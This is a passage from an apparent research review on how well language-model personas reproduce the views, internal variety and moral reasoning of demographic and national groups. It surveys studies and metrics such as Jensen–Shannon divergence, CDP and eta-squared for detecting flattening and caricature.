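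The models tested in SimBench date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. Scores rose with model size and correlated at 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning on which models have kept improving. But longer reasoning before answering brought no meaningful gain, and studies from late 2026 do not suggest that better models have solved the problem.

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), published by the Pew Research Center in September 2026, reports that Pew's synthetic panelists estimated public opinion poorly and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Republicans are numerous and write a great deal, so a shortage of text is unlikely to explain the errors for them. A house style that leans away from Republican views fits better, and would be consistent with what Santurkar and colleagues saw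 in text-davinci-003. The cause may be different for Black adults, a minority whose views other people often describe.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026) makes the most direct use of the population-average baseline. Ratto prompted three leading models with personas defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment, and compared their answers with those groups' answers in ten high-quality surveys of the US and Canada, on seven topics from health and crime to politics and values. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. Across all questions, the models were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

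Part of that failure could come from getting the overall level wrong, which would matter little for the differences between personas. That probably does not explain all of it, because the models also rarely reproduced which groups differed most. This is a serious problem for persona conditioning, because adding a group to the prompt is supposed to add information about that group.

Ratto also found that different models sometimes misrepresent the same group in different directions on the same question. Comparing models therefore gives developers an easy way to detect errors where no survey exists. If 90% of group C accept the duty in one model's simulation and 40% do in another's, at least one model is badly wrong. Agreement between models would be much weaker evidence that they are right, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

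### Views from outside the West

Most of these studies concern differences within North America. For other countries, developers have tried naming the country in the prompt, writing the prompt in the local language, and using a model trained for the region. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested all three in India, with six models built for Indian languages and six global ones.

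They first placed the models on a map of national values based on ten questions from the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to self-expression. No model landed in India's quarter of the map. Without a special prompt, every Indian model was farther from India than the United States was, so the average American would have been a better guide to Indian values than any of them.

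Ten questions are a thin basis for judging a culture, so a second test used 94 survey questions on which Indian and American opinion diverge. For each model *m*, the researchers calculated

$$\text{tilt} = \frac{\mathrm{Sim}(m,\text{India}) - \mathrm{Sim}(m,\text{US})}{1 - \mathrm{Sim}(\text{India},\text{US})}$$

where Sim is the similarity between two distributions of answers, from 0 to 1. A tilt of 1 means that the model matches India as closely as possible, and −1 means the same for the United States. Sarvam-M, which came closest to India on the map among the Indian models, had a tilt of −0.22. The test needs the raw probabilities behind a model's answers, so the researchers could not run it on GPT-4o. Without a special prompt, none of the other eleven models leaned significantly towards India, though several were roughly neutral.

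One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. In India, 53% of respondents called it very or somewhat good and 17% called it very bad. In the United States, 63% called it very bad. Sarvam-M gave that answer a probability of 98%, so it misrepresented American opinion too, by overstating how common the majority view was. Calling this "American values" is slightly misleading, since it doesn't reflect many Americans' views either.

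Prompting had little effect. Telling a model that it was an average person in India moved the global models about 20% closer to India on the map, but the Indian models only 6%. On the survey questions, the same instruction changed the Indian models' tilt by 0.02 on average. Asking the question in Hindi changed it by 0.04, and writing the instructions in Hindi as well changed it by 0.06. Naming the country helped Abels and colleagues' demographic personas much more, so a developer should probably test country prompts in each country rather than rely on either result.

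The language of the prompt can change answers without making them more representative. In *Clash of Languages*, Wang (2026) had 11 models write roughly 74,000 passages in 16 languages, arguing for, arguing against or staying neutral on 14 political and social topics. Where the "neutral" passages fell between the two sides depended about five times as much on the language as on the model. The models also shifted in similar ways, so switching models would not remove the effect. A difference between Hindi and English answers doesn't show that the Hindi answers are closer to what Hindi speakers think. Hindi questions moved the Indian models 18% closer to India on the map of values, but Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues found that this happened because the models had moved towards the United States.

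Training for the region did not help much either. All twelve models did better on multiple-choice questions about customs in the United States than on those about customs in India. Gajendra, an Indian model built on Llama 2, answered 45% of the Indian questions correctly, compared with 57% for Llama 2 itself. The researchers compared four Indian models with their originals, and only one had improved, by about 3 points. They blame a shortage of text rooted in Indian culture, especially for pretraining. Most of the models were small and are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones, but the shortage of text will be slower to change.

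Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues also had 115 Indian participants write short texts on subjects such as a favourite festival, some with suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. Both models introduced Westernised or exoticised writing. Writing such texts is closer to producing training data than answering any survey question is, and the result shows why fluent Hindi is weak evidence that a persona reasons like someone from India.

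Relying on correlations can make a model look better at speaking for a group than it is. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared countries' positions across many topics in the World Values Survey and found that most pairs correlated at between 0.7 and 0.95. A model that had learned only what people everywhere tend to value could therefore correlate well with India, which is another reason to compare it with the population average. Counting names and local details as understanding can have the same effect. *Beyond Surface Cues* (Shrestha, 2026) found clear signs of the original language in 89,253 texts that 12 models wrote in English, French and Chinese. These signs became much harder to detect after translation, and harder again with the names masked. A developer can likewise translate persona texts and mask the names of people and places, then check whether anything distinctive remains.

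It also helps to separate the effect of language from the effect of country. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) does this by including several countries for some languages, such as Egypt, Jordan and Morocco for Arabic. If a model gives the same answers for all three, it is responding to the language rather than the country.

### Whether the method is weakest for the people it should protect

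Developers use personas to keep views that ordinary synthetic data loses, but those are mostly the views of people whom models represent badly. If little text by a group's members exists, a model will seldom produce their views by default, and for the same reason it will simulate them poorly when prompted to.

Several findings support this pessimistic conclusion. Ratto's three models were least accurate for disadvantaged groups, and the Indian results show much the same for a whole country. The polling firm Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* reports that simulated answers to common political questions came within four points of the real totals, but that errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Some of the 30-point error may be noise in the human data, since a subgroup of 25 people has a margin of error of about 20 points. Verasight also sells surveys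 of real people, so it has a commercial interest in poor results for simulated ones.

Other findings fit the argument less well. Wu and colleagues' models predicted larger demographic groups less accurately than smaller ones, the opposite of what the argument implies. In SimBench, specifying gender or age hardly lowered the score. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* found larger errors for Democrats (13.8 points) than for Republicans (11.7), whereas Pew singled out Republicans. Verasight's twins pulled every group towards an even split, which causes the largest errors where a group is most united. The firm's commercial interest does not explain why one party had larger errors than the other, so which party is simulated less accurately probably depends on the system and the questions.

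A group's size is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will simulate it. Young women with degrees in a small province may be few, but they have much in common with people who write a lot online. Accuracy probably depends more on how much a group's answers differ from those a post-trained model tends to give, and on whether its members or outsiders wrote the text about it. No study here cleanly separates these two causes. Group C would be at a disadvantage on both, as would many of the moral minorities that developers most want to include. The pessimistic conclusion seems right for these groups, though it does not extend to every small group.

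How well the model represents a group's views should affect how many personas the group gets. If the invented model from the table played group C's 333 personas under equal allocation, only about 150 of them would accept the duty, when about 300 should. Under proportional sampling, about 9 texts would have this error. Giving a group more weight therefore helps only if the model can represent its views accurately, and otherwise does harm. If the model fails against either baseline for a group on questions close to the subject of the data, the developer would do better to pay some of the group's members for interviews or for texts of their own.

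## Measuring whether differences between and within groups survive

A simulation can match the invented population's overall agreement of 35.7% while erasing or exaggerating the differences between its groups. For example, it would exaggerate them if it had 26% of group A, 72% of group B and 98% of group C accept the duty to take in a parent.

Differences within a group are just as easy to lose. Suppose ten members of group B rate the duty from 0 (none) to 10 (absolute) and answer 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Ten personas who all answer 6 have the same average, but they would all write in favor of a moderate duty, and the views of the three members who mostly reject it would be missing.

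A developer can spot such errors by eye when there are three groups and one question, but with forty groups and two hundred questions, the developer needs summary statistics to see whether the groups are too close together or too far apart, and how much variety remains within each.

### Divergence between groups

*Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD) measures how different two distributions are. It is the entropy *H* of their average minus the average of their entropies:

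$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,r) = H\!\left(\frac{p+r}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(r)}{2}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

JSD is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. To apply it to a set of groups, Chae and colleagues average the groups' distributions with equal weight. They compute the JSD between each group's distribution and that average, and take the mean over groups and questions. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (CDP) is this mean for the simulated groups divided by the mean for the real ones.

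In the invented population, the equal-weight average is 58.3% agreement, and the midpoint between that and group A's 30% is 44.2%. The entropy is 0.990 for the midpoint, 0.881 for group A and 0.980 for the average, so group A's divergence is 0.990 − (0.881 + 0.980)/2, or 0.060. Group B's divergence is 0.001 and group C's is 0.100, which gives a mean of 0.053. The exaggerated simulation has a mean of 0.090, so its CDP is 169%.

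| Simulation | A | B | C | Overall | Mean divergence | CDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 30% | 55% | 90% | 35.7% | 0.053 | 100% |
| Same in every group | 35.7% | 35.7% | 35.7% | 35.7% | 0 | 0% |
| Exaggerated | 26% | 72% | 98% | 35.7% | 0.090 | 169% |
| B and C swapped | 30% | 90% | 55% | 41.3% | 0.053 | 100% |
| Most common answer only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 20.0% | 0.280 | 525% |

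CDP is useful for small groups because it weights all groups equally, so group C counts as much as group A despite being a fortieth of its size. But the percentages exaggerate the errors, since JSD grows roughly with the square of a difference. When Chae and colleagues increased every country's distance from the average by half in real survey answers, CDP rose to 231–254%. The square root of CDP therefore better reflects the size of the gaps, at least when they are moderate.

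### What different personas do to the differences between countries

Chae and colleagues had four open models answer six World Values Survey questions as people from six countries, and a Big Five personality test as people from three countries. They simulated 300 respondents per country with each of three kinds of persona. The first kind named only the country, the second expanded one-line personas from PersonaHub, and the third listed many attributes, following DeepPersona.

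Personas that named only the country had a CDP of 184–501%, depending on the model and the questionnaire. PersonaHub-style personas had 44–99%, and DeepPersona-style personas had 14–59%. The square root of CDP gives the size of the gaps between countries relative to their real size. The gaps were about 1.4 to 2.2 times their real size with country-only personas, and about 40% to 80% of their real size with DeepPersona-style personas.

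The DeepPersona-style personas often looked best by ordinary measures of accuracy. Their answers had the lowest average JSD from the same country's real answers in six of the eight combinations of model and questionnaire. A developer who chose personas by that score would usually have picked the ones that lost most of the differences between countries.

Accuracy scores do not reveal the loss of differences between countries because the models' other errors are much larger. Chae and colleagues replaced each country's real answers with the average across all countries, which removes every national difference. The resulting error was only 9% of a typical simulation's error on the values questions and 2% on the personality test.

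The DeepPersona-style result may reflect the sampling more than the models. Chae and colleagues drew religion, housing, values and other attributes from the same fixed list for every country, which they name as a possible cause of the flattening. Using one list is the same kind of mistake as assigning group and residence independently. Sampling attributes within each country might remove much of the flattening.

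An average CDP can also hide opposite errors. With Google's Gemma-3-4B, PersonaHub-style personas had a nearly perfect average CDP of 99% on the values questions, but Kenya's divergence was almost twice its real value, while Australia's and India's were less than 40% of theirs. The simulated answers were also far from the real ones overall, with an average JSD of 0.331, compared with 0.085 for the most accurate simulation. So the developer should look at each group's divergence as well as the average.

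### The right amount of difference between the wrong groups

The swapped simulation in the table scores 100%, even though it gives groups B and C each other's views. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) add a check for this. They compute the distance between every pair of groups, once for the real answers and once for the simulated ones, and compare the two lists in two ways. *Adaptability* is the median simulated distance divided by the median real distance, so a value below 1 means the simulated groups are too close together. *Structure* is the rank correlation between the lists, which shows whether the groups that differ most in reality also differ most in the simulation.

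The real distances are 25 points between A and B, 35 between B and C, and 60 between A and C. In the swapped simulation they are 60, 35 and 25. The median is 35 both times, so adaptability is 1, but the order is reversed, so structure is −1. Three groups allow only a few possible rankings, so structure is informative only with many more groups.

Da Silva and colleagues used 687 demographic groups for most questions, defined by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. They tested models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on questions about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and social trust. The median accuracy score was 0.83 out of 1, but the median structure score was 0.06. Even the accuracy is unimpressive, because giving every group the survey's average answers was at least as accurate in 157 of 164 tests.

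Before any extra training, the models made groups too similar in 43 of 52 tests and too different in the other nine. Only one of those nine had a structure above 0.1. The models responded to the demographic details in the prompt, but mostly in ways unrelated to how the real groups differ.

Some of this failure comes from noise in the survey. The groups average about 39 respondents, so chance accounts for part of the distances measured between them. Even a second survey of the same population would score below 1 on structure, and that score is the fair benchmark.

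### How much a person's group explains

Another way to detect caricature is to calculate η² (eta-squared), the variance between groups divided by the total variance in answers. Group membership explains 6.6% of the variation in the invented population, because most disagreement about the duty occurs within groups, but it explains 17% in the exaggerated simulation.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared η² for real and simulated answers to 19 questions with ordered answer scales, three from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. They gave two Claude and two Llama models each respondent's demographics, which for the General Social Survey included political views. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real attitudes to gender roles, but they explained 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers. They explain about 1.5%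 of the real variation in confidence in banks, but explained up to 67% of the simulated variation. The actual share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories.

Chen and colleagues then checked whether the simulated answers could be used to find the group with the most extreme view. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the typical gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the real one for the American questions and 2.5 times for the international ones. The most extreme group in the simulation was the wrong one in 50% and 72% of cases, respectively. The simulation also produced large divisions where the real ones are small. On whether government or individuals should provide for people, answers differ between education levels by less than 5 points in reality and by 74 points in the simulation. Personas with this fault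 could teach the final model that graduates and non-graduates hold opposing moral views on welfare.

The most extreme examples are convincing, but the typical figures probably overstate the problem. Chen and colleagues calculated the real figures from whole surveys but the models' figures from about 100 respondents per question. Among 100 people, seven political categories would appear to explain about 6% of the variation even if politics had no effect. For the American questions, the models' figures exceeded the real ones by a median of between 2.6 and 10.4 percentage points, so chance could account for much of the difference. Small groups also inflate the gap between the highest and lowest group in the same way. A developer can avoid this bias by calculating both figures from samples of the same size.

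Larger models did no better in this study. Sonnet exaggerated the effect of group membership more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. When asked for probabilities, the larger models came close to the overall distribution of answers, so checking only the totals would not have revealed the problem.

### Variety within groups

The simplest check within a group compares the standard deviation of simulated and real answers, which for the ten members of group B is 2.4 in reality and 0 in the simulation. Where answers have no natural order, the *effective number of answers* does the same job:

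$$E = \frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

where *p* is the share who choose each answer. If everyone gives the same answer, *E* is 1, and if people use five answers equally, it is 5. The ten real members of group B have an *E* of 8.3 and their simulated counterparts 1. A higher value is not always better, though. Members of group C have an *E* of 1.2 on the yes-or-no question because 90% of them agree. Setting every group to 35.7% raises that to 1.8, so a developer who simply maximised variety within groups would reward the simulation that erased the group's view.

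Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, used this statistic and several others to study what they call persona collapse, in which a model given many different personas produces only a few kinds of behaviour. They built 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each and gave them to eight models, mostly open ones of moderate size. Playing these personas, the models took a 44-item personality test, judged 131 ethical scenarios on a five-point scale and introduced themselves in free text. For comparison, the researchers had answers to the personality test from 2,058 Americans.

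One measure, *coverage*, is based on representing each person's 44 answers as a point in space, with a sphere around it that reaches a set number of neighbours. Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one persona, and it ranged from 0.06 to 0.80. Another measure estimates diversity as the number of independent ways in which people with similar answers differ. It was 14.4 for people and between 4.6 and 7.3 for seven of the eight models. The eighth, MiniMax-M2-Her, would rank first on diversity alone, with a score of 22.3, but it had the lowest coverage, so its personas varied in ways that people do not.

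Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely helped, so a collection the size of PersonaHub may not restore variety just by being large.

Results on the personality test did not carry over to the ethical scenarios. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, gave the middle answer 84% of the time on the personality test and had an *E* of 1.4, compared with 3.7 for people. On the ethical scenarios it had the highest *E* of any model, 4.3. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B covered the human range best on personality, yet its *E* on the ethical scenarios was 1.2, and on 17 of them every persona gave the same answer. Xiao and colleagues had no human answers to the scenarios, so some of that agreement may be correct. Still, a developer who wants moral texts should measure variety on moral questions.

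In free-text self-introductions, the models mentioned the persona's gender 89% of the time and country 86%, but age only 30% and social class 23%. With MiniMax-M2-Her, 83% of the variation in linguistic features came from differences between repeated introductions by the same persona. A dataset of such texts would look diverse, but little of that diversity would come from differences between personas.

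### Comparing personas with members and with outsiders

None of these statistics can detect misportrayal. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) reports the most direct test for it. The study recruited 3,200 participants in the United States and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, including combinations such as Black women. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, also answered as each identity, giving 100 responses per question.

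The questions were open-ended. One was about what it is like to have the identity in American society today, others were about political opinions, and some had participants judge whether a message was toxic or reword a text more positively. For each model response, the researchers found the most similar response by a member and by an outsider, and tested which was closer. They repeated the comparison with five other measures of similarity, based on word overlap, numerical representations of meaning, and a five-point rating of each response.

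On the question about life in America, the six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models were significantly closer to outsiders in 23 of them for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the political questions, this happened most often for non-binary people (32 of 48 comparisons), followed by people with impaired vision and members of Generation Z (27 each) and women (26). It happened in only 15 comparisons for white people. The toxicity and rewording tasks showed no such effect.

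Wang and colleagues' explanation is that outsiders often name an identity more than its members do. This can also be true when the group is a majority. White Americans, for example, seldom mention being white, while people of other races may have reason to mention it. The shopkeeper probably never calls himself a member of group C when he writes about his family.

The test is limited because members' and outsiders' answers often did not differ significantly. Where they are nearly the same, being closer to the outsiders' answers is a small error. The result matters more for groups whose members clearly describe themselves differently from how others imagine them.

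Flattening was more consistent than misportrayal. On every question, all four models gave less varied answers than the members of each group did, by nearly every measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points on the rating scale in 100 responses. When answering as non-binary people, the models often wrote about how hard it is to have their pronouns ignored, as if everyone in the group had the same experience. One non-binary participant described using both "he" and "they".

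As one remedy, Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. This usually moved the answers of Black personas closer to those of actual group members, though there were exceptions and the benefit for white personas was smaller. They also raised GPT-4's temperature, which increased variety, but at 1.4 the text became nonsense, and even then its variety matched people's only in the range of words. Demographic labels were unnecessary for developers who want a wide range of answers without claiming to represent anyone. Unrelated personal details, such as owning a cat named George, produced the widest range in three of the four models.

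### When flattening and caricature appear

Some of these studies report simulated groups that are too similar, and others report groups that are too different. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from what the prompt contains. A country or political label tends to determine the answer when the prompt contains little else, but has less effect when the prompt also includes two dozen attributes unrelated to the label. That would explain why Chae and colleagues found exaggerated group differences with country-only prompts and flattened differences with long lists of attributes. It is also consistent with Bhattacharyya and colleagues' finding that added detail brought personas closer together.

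How much a persona's politics affects a model's answers also depends on the question. In Chen and colleagues' study, politics explained most of the variation in the models' answers on gender roles, a subject on which American parties are known to differ. In Xiao and colleagues' ethical scenarios, a persona's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model. The studies used different models and personas, so the subject may not be the only cause of this gap. But *CoMPosT*, an earlier study by Cheng and colleagues, also suggests that the subject matters.

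Cheng and colleagues measured caricature in free text without any human answers. They generated texts by a persona with no topic and texts on a topic with no persona, and identified the words that distinguished the two sets. They then scored each text by a persona on a topic from 0 (resembling the topic texts) to 1 (resembling the persona texts). GPT-4's scores were highest for general, uncontroversial topics such as health or relationships, and fell as the topic became more specific. Non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest scores in an online forum setting. *A Tale of Two Identities* compared 1,512 personas written by three models with human-authored responses and found a similar pattern, with the models overemphasizing racial markers and culturally coded language.

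A low score in Cheng and colleagues' test does not rule out stereotypes. For example, one of their simulated women wrote an enthusiastic review of a vacuum cleaner, even though the simulated women scored low. A high score might sometimes reflect an accurate portrayal, because real members of a group may bring up their identity when they discuss health. Developers can still use the effect of specific topics, since asking personas about an 81-year-old father who can no longer live alone should produce less caricature than asking them about family.

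Flattening and caricature can also occur together. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT play 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies and rate social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings were close to the real ones. But simulated Democrats and Republicans rated parties and ideological groups 10–20 points differently from their real counterparts, mostly with more hostility, and the ratings within each party varied far too little.

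Overstating a change while understating the spread of responses is worse for research than either error alone. In the real data, partisans' preference for their own party over the other had grown by 7.8 points since 2012, with a standard deviation of 31.4. In the simulated data, it had grown by 12.5 points, with a standard deviation of 16.1. A researcher who used the simulation to plan a survey would conclude that 16 respondents were enough for an 80% chance of detecting the change, when 129 were needed. The simulated relationships between traits and opinions were also unreliable. In regressions on the simulated data, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from the real ones, and about a third of these had the opposite sign.

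A model can make both errors without using stereotypes, simply by giving the most common answer for each group, as in the last row of the table. Group A then always rejects the duty, and groups B and C always accept it. The gap between A and B grows from 25 points to 100, the gap between B and C shrinks from 35 points to 0, and all variety within the groups disappears. CDP rises to 525%, and group membership explains 100% of the variation.

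This probably accounts for part of the exaggeration that Chae and colleagues found, because all 300 simulated respondents from a country received the same prompt. It probably explains less of Chen and colleagues' results, since the influence of group membership was also too strong when they asked the models for probabilities instead of a single answer. JSD also doesn't take the order of the answers into account. It is just as high when every simulated German answers 6 and every simulated Kenyan 7 as when they answer 1 and 10.

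A high CDP or η² is therefore ambiguous until the developer has checked the variety within groups. If that variety is missing, the developer should first change how the model produces its answers, for example by giving it individual life details or having it state probabilities. If the variety is about right but the differences between groups are still too large, the model represents the groups inaccurately, and the developer needs better information about their members.

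### Statistics to report

A developer who publishes a persona set or a dataset made with one should give these figures for questions close to the subject of the data, and state how many real and simulated people each is based on:

- The average answer in every group, real and simulated, with the margin of error of the real figure.
- CDP, both overall and for each group.
- The rank correlation between real and simulated distances, if there are enough groups, or otherwise the order of the groups on each question.
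- The share of variation that group membership explains, in real and simulated samples of equal size.
- The standard deviation or effective number of answers within each group, as a ratio to the real value.
- For free text, how often the personas' texts are closer to texts by members than to imitations by outsiders.
- All the same figures for a second random sample of real people. If 24 members of group C differ from another 24 as much as they differ from the personas, the sample is too small to show whether the simulation is wrong.

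## Checking whether moral reasoning carries over or only the verdict

Most of the statistics so far compare stances, but persona answers used as training data consist mostly of reasons. The verdict may take up ten words of a 200-word answer, and getting the percentage of each stance right is of little use if the reasons in the other 190 words are wrong.

Two members of the same Catholic parish might oppose assisted dying for different reasons. One, a retired pharmacist, believes that nobody may intentionally end an innocent life, even at the person's own request. He accepts giving morphine that may shorten a life if the aim is to relieve pain, and stopping a treatment whose burdens have come to outweigh its benefits. The other is a woman who visits dying parishioners. In her experience, people ask to die when they feel they are a burden, and she thinks the parish owes them company and care.

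The two would give the same answer in a survey. But suppose a patient wants her ventilator turned off because her care is costing her children too much. The pharmacist can accept this request, but it is exactly the kind that worries the visitor. A persona that writes only "my faith forbids it" agrees with both about assisted dying but offers no guidance about the ventilator, so a final model trained on that text would have to guess.

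Models can match human verdicts while attributing different motives. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) reused two surveys about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services nobody provided. The doctor either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models answered the same questions while playing personas with an age, a gender and a student status. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were when the doctor reported the fraud rather than stayed silent, on a six-point scale. The human figures come from the smaller survey, with 125 people.

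| Rating of the doctor | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acts from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wants to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Acts from self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wants to harm the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

The models matched people in judging the doctor's character more favourably when the doctor reported the colleague. But people did not think the doctor who reported was any keener to help others, and they suspected the doctor of more hostility toward the colleague. An essay by one of these personas would probably praise the doctor as selfless, whereas a real person might approve of the report and still distrust the doctor. The study covers one scenario and contains no written reasons, so it cannot show how common such gaps are.

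### Comparing the considerations people and personas cite

The most direct test is to ask members of a group and the personas to explain their views, then list the considerations in each explanation. The explanations should be free text because open answers can reveal ways of framing a question that fixed categories would hide, as *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) argues. The comparison should be between people and personas who reach the same verdict. If a third of the parishioners who oppose assisted dying mention the fear of being a burden and almost none of the opposing personas do, the personas are missing that argument.

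*Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022), an early study of political identity, controlled for the verdict in this way. It gave models from the GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and OPT families a scenario, a liberal or conservative identity, and a verdict to justify, so identity could affect only the justification. Simmons measured the justifications using Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people's morals rest on five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. According to the theory, American liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw more evenly on all five. Each foundation's score was its share of the foundation-related words in a text, so a text with six such words, three of them about authority, would score 50% on authority.

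Each model received 12,000 prompts, which combined 3,000 scenarios with two identities and two verdicts. Simmons compared liberal and conservative texts for every combination of four models, five foundations and three word lists. In 49 of the 60 combinations the difference went in the direction the theory predicts, and in the other 11 it was smaller than one point. In a second comparison, with explanations that several people had written for the same everyday situations, the model's choice of foundations was generally further from the human average than an individual person's was.

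A persona that follows the theory's predictions is weak evidence of conservative reasoning, because a stereotype of conservatives would follow them too. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) has the same limitation. Its female personas emphasised care, its male personas authority, and its Chinese personas authority and sanctity, which is roughly what someone relying on stereotypes might guess. Word counts also don't capture the structure of an argument, so "My faith forbids it" and a careful case for deferring to the Church could both score highly on authority.

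Models also give too many reasons. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and model-written answers to a question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The typical human answer raised one theme and the typical model answer four. The model answers were about two and a half times as long, so length explains only part of the difference. They were also more alike, and only 11% asked for the data to be deleted, compared with 30% of the human answers. The question concerned privacy, but the same tendency would seriously damage moral texts. If the pharmacist and the visitor each mention the sanctity of life, pressure on the frail, palliative care and the risk of abuse, the data no longer contains two ways of reasoning.

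Simulated interviews have tended to reproduce opinions better than experiences. In *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024), qualitative researchers interviewed participants played by a language model and found that the views often mirrored those of real people they had interviewed. But the answers were comprehensive before anyone asked a follow-up question, and the researchers doubted their depth. One argued that the strength of qualitative research is capturing unique, embodied experiences. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), which concerns design choices, many simulated justifications read like impersonal guidelines. The visitor's objection comes from experiences at particular bedsides. A model can invent such an experience, but the invented one will usually illustrate a reason the model would have given anyway.

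Some kinds of reasons may be harder for models than others. *MotiveBench* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested seven model families on 600 questions about human motives. The models had particular difficulty with love and belonging, and their answers tended to be too rational and too idealistic. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) reports that models bring up religion for abstract existential questions but underuse it as practical guidance on relationships, grief and everyday choices. If personas share these habits, they will be worst at representing views like those of the bus driver and the visitor, which depend on belonging to a family or a parish.

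None of these studies compares the reasons members of a small moral community give for a verdict with the reasons their personas give for the same verdict. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson came closest by comparing personas' free-text answers with those of group members and outsiders, but they did not separate reasons from stances.

### Changing a fact that should matter

What would change a person's mind also shows their reasons. Suppose the patient has excellent care and constant company, feels no pressure, and still asks to die. This should weaken the visitor's objection but not the pharmacist's. A developer can give both versions of the case to members and personas and compare how much their verdicts change. This test doesn't depend on how well people explain themselves, so it also works for those who write only one sentence.

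Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, ran a test of this kind without personas. They took 30 short scenarios on which human and model ratings had agreed almost perfectly and changed a few words in each, sometimes a single letter. They then had 374 Americans and four models rate the scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Each participant saw either the original or the changed versions.

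| What the person does, before and after the change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns to release *wrongfully* / *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Pays off debts before buying *things for themselves* / *food for their children* | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Sets traps to kill *stray cats* / *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Cuts off a local elder's beard to *shame* / *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |

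Human ratings moved by 2.20 points on average. GPT-4o-mini's moved by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75, and Llama 3.1 70B's by 1.18. Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, was only slightly closer to the human figure, at 1.25. Training on human answers evidently did not teach it much about which facts people care about.

Some of the changed scenarios are odd, such as closing a lift door on "an elderly mosquito", and people may have rated those near zero because they found them confusing. The models are also old, and newer ones probably overlook a changed word less often. But noticing that a fact has changed is easier than knowing how much it matters to the pharmacist.

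A model's moral judgments can also shift when people's do not. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that emotional cues systematically shifted models' moral judgments, while people's judgments of the same material showed no such pattern. This complicates the design of the test, because *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists emotional salience among the things known to move human judgments, along with how outcomes are framed and how close the people involved are to each other. The developer can therefore use the literature to find facts to change, but still needs human answers to both versions of each case.

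People also respond to facts that have no bearing on the merits, such as where their party stands. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means processing information to reach a conclusion one already favours. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) reran four American studies with ten models. In one original study, participants who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved toward their party's position on an energy law. The models did not reproduce such patterns. Across the experimental conditions of each study, the correlation between human and model results was never strong, and the highest was 0.53. Adding demographic personas in the study about fracking and carbon nanotubes did not produce the human pattern either.

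Pate and colleagues cite a conflicting 2025 study by Dash and colleagues, in which models given a political affiliation or gender showed human-like motivated reasoning. The two results are hard to reconcile, partly because seven of the ten models left too many questions unanswered in at least one of the four studies. A developer may not want to teach the final model motivated reasoning, but if personas lack it, their texts will portray partisans as more open to argument than they are.

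### Swapping a label that should not matter

The next test keeps the case the same and changes the persona. The developer could give the model the visitor's interview twice, once labelled as a woman's and once as a man's. If the "man" argues from Church law and the "woman" from compassion, the reasons are coming from the label. Answers also vary between identical runs, so that variation is the baseline. If two runs of the same persona share 60% of their considerations and the swapped versions share 58%, changing the label had almost no effect.

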